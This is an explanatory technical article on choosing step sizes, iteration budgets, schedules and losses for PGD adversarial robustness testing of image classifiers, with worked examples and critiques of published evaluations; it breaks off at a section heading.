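# Step Sizes, Iteration Budgets and Auto-PGD in Adversarial Robustness Testing

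## What a PGD robustness test does and what its settings control

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard method for testing whether an image classifier keeps its answer when someone deliberately alters the image by a small amount. The alteration, called a perturbation, is often too small for a person to notice. An altered image that makes the classifier err is called an adversarial example. PGD uses full access to the model to search for one. It computes how the model's error responds to each pixel, shifts the pixels to increase the error, and repeats. The tester then reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the search.

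Measured robust accuracy depends on the search as well as on the classifier. Two testers who attack the same model with different step sizes or numbers of steps can get different results.

### The search problem and the PGD update

Let $x$ be an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and $y$ its correct label. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from $y$. The tester fixes a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), the largest change that the test allows, and a norm in which to measure it. The L-infinity norm measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single pixel value. With that norm, the constrained problem that Croce and Hein (2020) set out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* becomes

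$$\max_{z}\; L(z, y) \quad \text{such that} \quad |z_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le z_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every pixel value } i.$$

Exact methods do not scale to networks of useful size, so PGD approaches the maximum in steps. From the current input $x_t$ it computes

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big),$$

where $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. The method raises the loss despite its name: it is gradient descent on the negative of the loss.

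With the sign function, each step changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues adopted this rule in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) because it simplifies the choice of step size.

For the L-infinity norm, projection clips each pixel value separately to the range from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$. A further clip to the range from 0 to 1 keeps the result a valid image. For example, if a pixel's original value is 0.020 and the radius is 8/255, about 0.031, its upper limit is 0.051 and its lower limit is 0, because 0.020 − 0.031 is negative. If a step moves the pixel from 0.048 to 0.056, projection returns it to 0.051.

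### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), which describes a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, defines robust accuracy as the fraction of images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. An attack checks only some of these perturbations. Finding one misclassified input proves that an image is not robust, but a search that finds none may have missed one. The measured robust accuracy is therefore always equal to or higher than the true value.

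Suppose a classifier labels ten images correctly before any attack. A weak run, perhaps with steps that are too short, breaks four of them, and the tester reports a robust accuracy of 60%. A better run on the same classifier breaks those four and two more, and the figure falls to 40%. The classifier's true robust accuracy is at most 40%, and may be lower, since nobody has shown that the other four images are safe.

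Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make the same point in terms of loss in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The true adversarial risk is the average, over test images, of the highest loss within the allowed set. No attack can exceed that loss, so the average loss an attack reaches is a lower bound on the risk. They call the gap between the two the model's "obscurity" to that attack. The gap can be very wide. When they re-attacked a denoising defence that had kept 75% accuracy under its original kind of evaluation, its accuracy fell to 0%.

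Ordinary mistakes in setting up PGD have had effects of similar size. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repeated the evaluation of a 2019 defence whose authors had run PGD without the sign function. The raw gradients were too small to move the image far, and robust accuracy on 100 images stood at 77%. With the sign step restored and 100 iterations in place of 50, it fell to 1%. The correction for a sound evaluation is usually smaller. Croce and Hein measured 44.04% on the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had released, against a reported 47.04%. (CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.)

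Published papers still include attacks with badly chosen settings. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) revisits an earlier result on cybersecurity classifiers, in which PGD was weaker than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single sign step of length $\varepsilon$. PGD should be the stronger attack, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists this comparison among its basic sanity tests. The cause was a step size of 0.01. PGD grew stronger as the step size increased, and overtook FGSM at about 0.05. These numbers do not carry over to image tests because the data were tables of normalised features.

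Certified methods prove that no allowed perturbation can succeed on a given image, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues left them out of the leaderboard because that bound is often far below the true value, especially for models that were not trained for certification.

### What each setting controls

Step size is the distance that one iteration moves the input before projection. Testers usually give it as a fraction of $\varepsilon$, because a step of 0.01 is a third of a radius of 0.03 but a thirtieth of a radius of 0.3. The iteration budget is the number of gradient steps per image in one run. In a run of $N$ sign steps of length $\alpha$, a pixel value can change by at most $N\alpha$. If $N\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, a run that starts at the original image never reaches the edge of the allowed set.

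A schedule changes the step size during a run, typically from long steps that cross the allowed set to short ones that refine a promising point. Momentum adds part of the previous movement to the current one, so a single gradient pointing in a different direction does not immediately redirect the search.

The attack starts from either the original image or a random point within the radius. Carlini and colleagues advise a random start, and note that it is almost the only difference between PGD and an older attack, the Basic Iterative Method. A random start helps when the gradient at the original image gives no useful direction.

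A restart is a new run on the same image from another starting point. An image counts as broken if any run succeeds, so the results have to be combined image by image. If the better run in the ten-image example had broken six images but missed one of the weak run's four, the two runs together would have broken seven. The bound would then be 30%, compared with 40% from the better run alone. The same rule applies when a tester combines different attacks.

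Restarting PGD from new random points lowered accuracy in tests by Mądry and colleagues, as the figures further below show, although another of their experiments suggested that restarts would add little. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images, and the searches ended at local maxima that were far apart but had closely clustered loss values. Restarts still lowered accuracy because a small difference in loss can decide whether an image near the classifier's boundary is misclassified. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that three random starts per input also raised PGD's success rate on more recent architectures, including vision transformers and CLIP models, which match images with text. Some increase was to be expected because the paper's earlier figures were averages over several runs,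 and the share of images misclassified in at least one run cannot be smaller than the average share per run. The ranking of the models did not change.

The loss determines which direction counts as uphill. Three losses recur in this literature, and two of them work on the logits, the raw class scores $z_k$ that the classifier converts into probabilities $p_k$:

- Cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label.
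- The margin loss, or CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is the highest logit among the wrong labels minus the logit of the correct label, $\max_{k \ne y} z_k - z_y$, and is positive exactly when the classifier errs.
- The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein introduced, divides that margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit, so that multiplying all logits by a constant leaves it unchanged.

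The choice matters most under gradient masking, where a model's gradients are unhelpful to an attack even though the model isn't robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives the example of a classifier so confident that its probabilities saturate and both loss and gradient come out as zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that a similar effect can come from randomness in the model or from long chains of repeated computation in which gradients vanish or explode.

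Croce and Hein demonstrated the saturated case on a 2019 CIFAR-10 model. When the probability of the correct label is close to 1, the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero, and computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero, so the sign step changes nothing. On this model, the gradient vanished for almost every pixel value. Dividing all logits by a constant made PGD effective again without changing any of the classifier's decisions. With their own attack, they measured 79.67% robust accuracy under cross-entropy and 44.50% under the DLR loss with five restarts.

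### Which point of a run counts

A run of 20 iterations visits 21 inputs, including the starting input. The last input may not have the highest loss, because a step of fixed length can overshoot a peak, and a fixed-step search can even end up cycling through the same inputs. For the same reason, the search can enter a region of misclassified inputs and then leave it.

The highest loss also doesn't guarantee an error. For example, a three-label classifier under cross-entropy might assign probabilities of 0.40 to the correct label and 0.35 and 0.25 to the others at one input, which it classifies correctly with a loss of 0.92. At another input, it might assign 0.45 to the correct label and 0.55 to one wrong label, which gives a misclassification with a loss of only 0.80. A program that saved only the highest-loss point would keep the first input and record the attack as a failure. The margin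 loss avoids this problem because it is positive at every misclassified input and never positive at a correctly classified one.

A test should check the model's prediction at every iteration and count the image as broken at the first misclassified input. Projection keeps every input the search visits within the allowed set, so any misclassified one is a valid adversarial example. Robust accuracy depends only on whether such an example exists, so later iterations don't affect the count.

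Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) did not follow this rule. All four returned the last point, even where an earlier one had succeeded. When they repeated one 2020 evaluation, this discarded a success on 23% of the images. The figure was 33% for a defence that transforms its input at random, but that is harder to interpret because such a model can give different predictions for the same input, so a single error during the attack may not recur.

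### The original settings and three complaints about them

Mądry and colleagues chose PGD settings that later tests adapted. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used a radius of 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, they used a radius of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale and trained the model against 7 steps of size 2. In their hardest CIFAR-10 test, they used 20 steps of the same size. All runs began at a random point.

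More search lowered the measured accuracy on both datasets. The CIFAR-10 model kept 50.0% against 7 steps and 45.8% against 20. For the MNIST model they varied the number of starting points as well:

| Steps per run | 1 starting point | 20 starting points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The CIFAR-10 step size of 2 is a quarter of the radius, a ratio still in use. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) evaluates its models using 20 steps of $\varepsilon/4$ from random starting points, with three restarts, and describes the step size as consistent with common protocols.

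Croce and Hein objected to three features of PGD in this form. First, the step size is fixed, which does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems, and the outcome depends heavily on the value chosen. Second, the steps do not depend on the iteration budget, so a run of 1,000 iterations begins with the same 20 steps as a run of 20. In their experiments, the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and extremely small steps did not lead to better results either. They concluded that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. Third, PGD uses the same step size whether the loss is rising or has stalled.

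Mądry and colleagues also saw the loss level off quickly, and took this as a sign that PGD solves the search problem about as well as any gradient-based method could. Croce and Hein tested models from the same 2017 work with Auto-PGD, a variant that adjusts its step size to the iteration budget and the progress of the search. Auto-PGD reached higher losses than PGD with momentum did at any of the seven step sizes they tried. With a fixed step size, the loss can therefore level off below its maximum.

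## Choosing a fixed step size

A fixed step has to be long enough for the run to cross the allowed set within its iteration budget, and short enough to land close to a maximum of the loss. The tester can calculate the lower limit with simple arithmetic, but the upper limit is harder to set because it depends on the shape of the loss, which the tester does not know in advance.

### How far a run can travel

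A run of $N$ sign steps of length $\alpha$ that starts at the original image, the centre of the allowed set, can reach the boundary only if $N\alpha \ge \varepsilon$. A random start can put a pixel value at one end of its range when the loss is highest at the other end, $2\varepsilon$ away, and the run then needs $N\alpha \ge 2\varepsilon$ to reach it.

For $\varepsilon = 8/255$, seven steps of 1/255 add up to 7/255, which falls short of the limit even from the centre. The tester would report a radius of 8/255 after testing a radius of 7/255. Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, which is more than the 16/255 needed to cross from one side to the other.

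Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model against an attack that takes seven steps of 2/255 from a random start, so it can move a pixel value by at most 14/255. That is more than enough to reach either limit of the allowed range from the centre, but a pixel value that starts within 2/255 of one limit cannot reach the other. With uniform random starts, about one pixel value in eight starts too far from the limit the attack is pushing it towards. Their 20-step test can move a pixel value by up to 40/255, which is enough to cross the whole range.

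Their MNIST setting of 40 steps of 0.01 adds up to 0.40, which is enough to cross the allowed range of most pixels. The full range at a radius of 0.3 is 0.60, which leaves a larger gap, but most MNIST pixels are black or nearly white, and pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. A black pixel can therefore move only between 0 and 0.3. Only grey pixels, with original values between 0.1 and 0.9, have a range wider than 0.40.

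A pixel value moves the full distance $N\alpha$ only if the gradient keeps the same sign at every step, because steps in opposite directions cancel. If the value moves up on six of ten steps and down on the other four, it ends two steps from where it began. With steps of 2/255, that is a net movement of 4/255, half the radius, whereas ten steps in the same direction would total 20/255.

This can happen with ordinary settings. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) measures how often PGD succeeds at each radius when perturbations are restricted to subspaces of varying dimension. With some standard step sizes, the perturbations stayed well short of $\varepsilon$, so the attack used a smaller radius than the experiment specified. The paper fixed this by choosing the step size as if the perturbation followed a random walk.

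The calculation is simplest in the L2 norm, which measures a perturbation by its Euclidean length. A walk of $N$ steps of length $\alpha$ in unrelated directions typically ends about $\alpha\sqrt{N}$ from its start. Setting that distance equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\alpha \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

For 100 steps, this is $\varepsilon/10$, ten times the $\varepsilon/100$ that would be enough on a straight path. Successive gradients are usually partly aligned, so the step size needed to reach the boundary normally lies between these two values.

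### Why sign steps of fixed length need not converge

Longer steps solve the problem of reach, but they make it harder to settle on a maximum. Suppose the loss depends on a single number $x$ between −1 and 1 and equals $-(x-0.3)^2$. It has one peak, at 0.3. A search with sign steps of length 0.25 starts at 0 and proceeds as follows:

1. At 0 the loss rises to the right, so the search moves to 0.25.
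2. At 0.25 the loss still rises to the right, so the search moves to 0.5.
3. At 0.5 the peak lies to the left, so the search moves back to 0.25.

From then on, the search alternates between 0.25 and 0.5. Each update depends only on the current input, so a search that returns to an earlier input repeats the same steps. More iterations would not reach any new inputs.

The sign function causes this because it keeps the gradient's direction but discards its size, which would indicate when the search is close to the peak. If the search multiplied the raw gradient by 0.25 instead, it would visit 0, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.2625, with each move half as long as the last, and would converge to 0.3. On neural networks, however, raw gradients can be too small to move the image at all, as in the 2019 defence that Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated.

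In the example, the two inputs in the cycle are one step apart on either side of the peak, so the nearer one is within $\alpha/2$ of it. Whether that is close enough depends on the classifier. Suppose it misclassifies the input only when $x$ is between 0.28 and 0.35. The search with steps of 0.25 never enters this interval, so the tester counts the image as robust. From 0, steps of 0.08 reach a misclassified input at 0.32, but only on the fourth iteration, so a budget of three would be too small. A different starting point can also help, since a single step of 0.25 from 0.07 reaches 0.32.

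The starting point matters because a fixed step confines the search to a grid. With $\alpha = \varepsilon/4$ and a start at the original image, each pixel value can take only nine positions, from $-\varepsilon$ to $+\varepsilon$ in steps of $\varepsilon/4$, unless the limits of 0 and 1 cut its range short. With $\alpha = \varepsilon/10$ there are 21 positions. A step of $2\varepsilon$ or more sends every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to one of its two limits at each iteration, so the search never tests anything in between.

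The second kind of cycle occurs on the boundary of the allowed set, where projection undoes part of each step. For example, the perturbations of two pixels may be limited to values between −1 and 1, with a loss that peaks outside this square, at (1.4, 0.1). A search from (0, 0) with steps of 0.25 reaches the right-hand edge at (1, 0) after four iterations. The next step leads to (1.25, 0.25), which projection returns to (1, 0.25). The step after that leads to (1.25, 0), which projection returns to (1, 0). The first perturbation stays at 1 while the second alternates between 0 and 0.25, so the search never reaches the best allowed point, (1, 0.1).

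Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that PGD often cycles this way on images it fails to break. Typically, they say, the search heads for a maximum outside the allowed set but is stuck on the set's surface. Some cycles contained more than two inputs, and cycles of four or more were much more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, whose images are larger. A repeated input proves that the rest of the run is useless, so a program can stop there. A later section on convergence covers this kind of early stopping.

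They never observed a cycle in the interior of the allowed set, although they accept that one is possible in theory. They suspect this is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and perturbations that change every value by less than 99% of the radius make up less than a trillionth of the volume.

However, an input counts as lying on the boundary if even one pixel value is at its limit. The other values may still oscillate inside their ranges, as the second value does in the two-dimensional example. The one-dimensional calculation therefore still applies to individual pixels, even if whole images never cycle in the interior.

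Shorter steps would reduce this oscillation but might not produce an adversarial example. Doldo and colleagues point out that an interior maximum may only lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label, without changing its prediction. In that case, locating the peak more precisely would not make the attack succeed.

### Common rules and what they assume

Testers commonly set the step size using one of three rules. The table applies them to a radius of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The last column shows how many iterations a pixel value needs to cross its full range if every step goes in the same direction.

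| Rule | Step in a 10-iteration run | Step in a 100-iteration run | Iterations to cross the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon/4$ | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| $\varepsilon/10$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20 |
| $2.5\varepsilon/N$ | 2 | 0.2 | 80% of the budget |

The first rule, $\varepsilon/4$, matches the CIFAR-10 setting of Mądry and colleagues. They published no comparison of step sizes, but reported that other settings did not lower accuracy significantly in their hardest CIFAR-10 test. They did not treat the ratio as a general rule. Their MNIST step was $\varepsilon/30$, and to plot the loss on CIFAR-10 they ran 100 steps of 0.3 at a radius of 8, or about $\varepsilon/27$.

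Doldo and colleagues used a step size of $\varepsilon/4$ with up to 1,000 iterations on 12 robust models, at radii of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They chose it because it gave relatively good results and because a comparison of step sizes in the Auto-PGD paper, described below, also favoured it, although they note that it was not the best for every model. The rule assumes a budget of at least eight iterations from a random start. Steps this large move the attack quickly but limit it to a coarse grid.

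The second rule, $\varepsilon/10$, comes from a search over step sizes by Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. The search used runs of 150 iterations, and the rule doesn't suit very short ones. Seven steps cover at most $0.7\varepsilon$, so a seven-iteration run that starts at the original image cannot reach the boundary. Reaching it takes 10 iterations, and crossing the full range from a random start takes 20.

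The third rule, $2.5\varepsilon/N$, is a convention that ties the step size to the number of iterations, $N$. The factor of 2.5 lets a run travel $2.5\varepsilon$ in total, which is enough for the longest possible crossing, $2\varepsilon$, and leaves $0.5\varepsilon$ for movement near the boundary. Mądry and colleagues did not follow this rule in their main settings. Their runs could travel $1.75\varepsilon$ in CIFAR-10 training, $5\varepsilon$ in the 20-step test and about $1.3\varepsilon$ in the 40-step test on MNIST.

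This third rule gives exactly $\varepsilon/4$ for 10 iterations and $\varepsilon/10$ for 25. It assumes that gradient signs rarely change, which is a weakness in long runs. With 1,000 iterations the step is $\varepsilon/400$. If the gradient for a pixel value changed sign at random, the value's net movement would typically be less than a tenth of $\varepsilon$, whereas steps of $\varepsilon/4$ would take it to a limit many times. A larger budget then makes the grid finer, but the search may explore only a small part of the allowed set.

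None of the three rules depends on the model under test. They set the step in proportion to the radius or the budget, but the loss surfaces of two models can differ greatly at the same radius.

### A grid of step sizes in three norms

Croce and Hein ran their search to compare PGD fairly with a new method, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB). FAB, which has no step size to set, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. PGD needs a step size, so they tested $\varepsilon/t$ for $t$ equal to 1, 2, 4, 10, 25 and 75.

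Croce and Hein compared step sizes on six models, three trained on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. For each dataset, one model was trained normally, one adversarially in the L-infinity norm and one adversarially in the L2 norm. They concentrated on large radii. For each step size, they made 10 runs of 150 iterations from random starts and showed the run that ended with the lowest robust accuracy, whereas the usual rule for restarts combines the runs image by image.

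Even the smallest step in the grid satisfies the reach condition, since 150 steps of $\varepsilon/75$ add up to $2\varepsilon$. Every run could therefore cross the allowed set in a straight line. The comparison tests how well each step size works under that condition, including how much travel the run loses by changing direction.

Croce and Hein then chose the value that worked best on average in each norm:

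| Norm | What it measures | Direction of each step | Chosen step |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Largest change to any pixel value | Sign of the gradient | $\varepsilon/10$ |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the perturbation | Gradient scaled to length 1 | $\varepsilon/4$ |
| L1 | Sum of all absolute changes | Sparse step that alters only some pixel values | $\varepsilon/2$ |

A fraction of $\varepsilon$ that suits one norm should not be reused for another, because it changes the image differently in each. In the L-infinity norm, a step of $\varepsilon/10$ shifts every pixel value by a tenth of its allowance. An L2 step of the same size spreads a tenth of a single shared allowance across all the pixel values. Each L1 step changed only 1% of the pixel values on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, so a run needs many steps to change a large part of the image.

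The random-walk rule does not reproduce these choices. In the L2 norm it gives about $\varepsilon/12$ for 150 iterations, a third of the step that Croce and Hein selected. The rule is meant to ensure that a perturbation can reach the boundary, and a step that does so need not be the one that causes the most misclassifications.

Choosing the step size that did best on average on the models under test gives PGD an advantage, as Croce and Hein acknowledge. They also used the same fractions on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes, for which they published no grid. There PGD was slightly stronger than FAB on average in both the L-infinity norm (26.91% robust accuracy against 27.83%) and the L2 norm (31.75% against 33.24%). The chosen steps were therefore usable on a dataset with much larger images, but may not have been the best ones for it.

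The average also hides large differences between models. Croce and Hein tested a 2020 CIFAR-10 defence, a ResNet-110 without adversarial training, at a radius of 8/255. They attacked the original classifier and a copy whose outputs they had divided by a million, the remedy for saturated gradients described earlier:

| Attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the original classifier | $\varepsilon/10$ | 90.2% |
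| PGD on the original classifier | $\varepsilon/2$ | 90.2% |
| PGD on the rescaled classifier | $\varepsilon/10$ | 12.9% |
| PGD on the rescaled classifier | $\varepsilon/2$ | 2.5% |
| FAB | none | 0.3% |

On the original classifier, the cross-entropy gradient was useless, and a step five times as long made no difference. After rescaling, the longer step fooled the classifier on 10.4 percentage points more of the images than the step that had performed best on average. A tester who compared the two step sizes only on the original classifier might have concluded from the identical results that the attack had converged, but such agreement is reassuring only when the gradients are informative.

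In other cases too, a well-chosen step size does not make up for an unsuitable loss or gradient masking. On the L-infinity-trained MNIST model, at an L2 radius of 2, PGD with the selected step of $\varepsilon/4$ and 100 restarts left 57.8% robust accuracy, while FAB with 100 restarts left 0.2%. On the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model, at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, PGD left 29.6% and FAB left 23.3%. The step size alone cannot explain these gaps, because FAB also follows a different gradient, that of the differences between logits.

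### Ten steps against a single full step

The 2026 ablation on cybersecurity data in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* is a useful test of the reach calculation because it fixed the budget at ten steps and changed only the step size. The classifier was a small neural network with two hidden layers. One of the two datasets, UNSW-NB15, contains network-traffic records with 43 numerical features. Each feature was rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a step of 0.01 moves every feature by a hundredth of a standard deviation.

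The paper reports a Robustness Index, the classifier's average accuracy over radii from 0 to 0.30, so a higher index means a weaker attack. The tests used nine radii above zero, evenly spaced from 0.033 to 0.30. The middle two columns of the table below apply the reach calculation to a run that starts at the original record.

| Attack | Furthest possible movement | Radii beyond reach, out of nine | Robustness Index on UNSW-NB15 |
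|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.724 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.674 |
| FGSM (one step of $\varepsilon$) | $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0.713 |

PGD was stronger than FGSM at the two step sizes large enough to reach every radius, and weaker at all the smaller ones. A ten-step run needs a step of at least 0.03 to reach the largest radius, 0.30, and the crossover lies between 0.02 and 0.05. Doubling the step from 0.05 to 0.10 lowered the index by only 0.005, which may be noise because each value comes from a single run. The drop from 0.761 to 0.679 is much larger and is consistent with small steps failing to reach the larger radii.

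*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* instead attributes the weakness to small radii, but this explanation does not fit the arithmetic. It argues that at a radius of 0.033, ten steps of 0.01 overshoot the boundary, projection clips them, and the search never reaches the boundary that FGSM jumps to directly. But projection puts any feature that overshoots its limit exactly on that limit, so a run with steps of 0.01 can reach the boundary at this radius after four iterations.

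Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, not the 0.30 that the paper assumes when it concludes that PGD recovers its full strength at large radii. At a radius of 0.30, PGD can cover only a third of the distance to the boundary, while FGSM covers all of it, so PGD's disadvantage is at the large radii. The paper makes the same mistake when it describes 0.01 as the conventional choice of the largest radius divided by the number of steps; that formula gives 0.03.

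The reach condition depends only on the radius, the step size and the number of steps, so it applies equally to images, although the paper treats the problem as specific to tabular data with rescaled features. On images, seven steps of 1/255 fail the condition at a radius of 8/255 because they can change a pixel by at most 7/255.

Its practical advice is better than its explanation. It recommends a step of $\varepsilon/N$, recalculated for each radius, which removes the largest shortfalls in the table. But this is the smallest step that lets a run starting at the original input reach the limit. If the gradient signs never change, ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ end at the same point as FGSM. If a feature moves the wrong way on one of the ten steps, it can end at $0.8\varepsilon$. With a step of $2.5\varepsilon/N$, a feature can move the wrong way on three of the ten steps and still reach its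 limit.

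## Decaying step sizes, momentum and adaptive optimisers

A step size that shrinks during a run can let an attack move far early on and make finer adjustments later. Momentum and adaptive optimisers use earlier gradients to change the direction or length of each step.

### What shorter steps add late in a run

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the loss is $-(x-0.3)^2$ and a search with sign steps of 0.25 alternates forever between 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose the tester instead halves the step after every two iterations, again starting from 0:

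| Step size | Inputs visited | Best input so far | Distance from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.125 | 0.375, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.0625 | 0.3125, 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.03125 | 0.28125, 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.015625 | 0.296875, 0.3125 | 0.296875 | 0.003125 |

Steps of length $\alpha$ are guaranteed to bring the search within $\alpha/2$ of the peak, so each halving of the step size halves this bound. The best input does not improve every time, however, and the steps of 0.125 only lead back to 0.25. If the classifier errs only between 0.28 and 0.35, as in the earlier example, this search finds an adversarial example on its fifth iteration.

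A fixed step of 0.0625 would also have reached 0.3125 from 0 in five iterations. The schedule is faster when the start is further away. From −1, the fixed step needs 21 iterations to reach 0.3125, while the schedule needs nine: six steps of 0.25, two of 0.125 and one of 0.0625.

### Conditions for convergence

Optimisation theory gives two classical conditions on the step sizes $\alpha_t$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \alpha_t = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \alpha_t^2 < \infty.$$

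The first condition lets the search travel any distance, however late in the run, and the second keeps the total effect of overshooting finite. If the loss is concave (shaped like a single dome, possibly with flat parts) and its gradients are bounded, a search that follows the raw gradient under these conditions converges to a maximum.

A standard bound shows how the two sums interact. Let $R$ be the distance from the start to a maximum $x^*$, and $G$ the largest gradient length. After $N$ projected gradient steps, the best input visited satisfies

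$$L(x^*) - \max_{t \le N} L(x_t) \;\le\; \frac{R^2 + G^2 \sum_{t=1}^{N} \alpha_t^2}{2 \sum_{t=1}^{N} \alpha_t}.$$

With a fixed step, the right-hand side falls towards $G^2\alpha/2$ but not below it. The table gives the right-hand side for four schedules with $R = G = 1$.

| Step at iteration $t$ | Infinite sum | Finite sum of squares | Bound after 100 steps | Bound after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
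| 0.1 | Yes | No | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| $1/\sqrt{t}$ | Yes | No | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| $1/t$ | Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| $1/2^t$ | No | Yes | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The $1/\sqrt{t}$ schedule fails the second condition, but its bound still falls to zero because the sum of the steps grows much faster than the sum of their squares. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, cite it as the classical choice for convex problems, where the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. The $1/t$ schedule meets both conditions but progresses slowly. At 100 steps, a typical budget for an attack, the fixed step has the lowest bound of the four. The classical conditions describe behaviour in the limit, so they do not identify the best schedule for a short run.

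In the last row, the steps shrink too quickly. If an attack starts with a step of $\varepsilon/4$ and halves it at every iteration, its steps add up to less than $\varepsilon/2$, so a run from the original image can never reach the edge of the allowed set, however many iterations the tester adds. The loss also levels off, which the tester could mistake for convergence.

For a neural network the guarantee is much weaker, because the loss is generally not concave. A search with decaying steps can settle at a local maximum or in a flat region, even though a better maximum may lie elsewhere in the allowed set. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a linear classifier, three labels and a single input value. The margin loss forms a valley over the allowed interval, and only the left-hand end is misclassified.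 A search that starts in the right half climbs to the right-hand end and fails. No schedule of sign steps can prevent this, because the gradient points away from the valley floor on both sides. A second random start raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%.

### Piecewise and cosine schedules

Attacks on neural networks mostly use schedules tied to the iteration budget $N$. A common piecewise schedule cuts the initial step $\alpha_0$ tenfold at two points in the run. With iterations numbered from 0 and cuts after a half and three quarters of the budget, it is

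$$\alpha_t = \begin{cases} \alpha_0 & t < N/2 \\ \alpha_0/10 & N/2 \le t < 3N/4 \\ \alpha_0/100 & t \ge 3N/4. \end{cases}$$

Almost all the movement happens in the first half of the run, and the total distance covered is only about $0.53N\alpha_0$. To cross the full range of $2\varepsilon$, the initial step must be at least about $3.8\varepsilon/N$, nearly twice the $2\varepsilon/N$ that a fixed step needs. Ten iterations from the original image with a fixed step of $\varepsilon/10$ can just reach the boundary, but with the piecewise schedule and the same initial step they cover at most $0.53\varepsilon$.

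A cosine schedule reduces the step gradually:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{N}\right), \qquad t = 0, \dots, N-1.$$

Its steps add up to $\alpha_0(N+1)/2$, about half the total distance for a fixed step of $\alpha_0$. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) describes an attack that lowers the step from $2\varepsilon$ to 0 in this way. The initial step is so large that reach is not a concern. In a 100-iteration run, the step stays above $\varepsilon$ for the first half and falls below $\varepsilon/4$ only for the last 23 iterations. The search therefore uses most of its iterations to jump between distant inputs and refines its position only near the end.

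In the same paper, Antoniou and colleagues compared a fixed step of $\varepsilon/4$ with the piecewise and cosine schedules of two other attacks. They attacked 15 robust CIFAR-10 models with 100 sign steps and no restarts, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss and then to the DLR loss during each run. Average robust accuracy was 0.13 percentage points lower with the piecewise schedule than with the fixed step, and 0.15 points lower with the cosine schedule.

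Both schedules lowered accuracy on all 15 models. The largest reduction was 0.40 points, from 50.27% to 49.87%, and the smallest was 0.01. These differences come from two separate comparisons, so other details of the runs may have contributed. They are also small compared with the effect of the loss. At the same fixed step, running cross-entropy and then the margin loss lowered accuracy by an average of 1.05 points relative to the better of the two losses alone.

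### Momentum before the sign function

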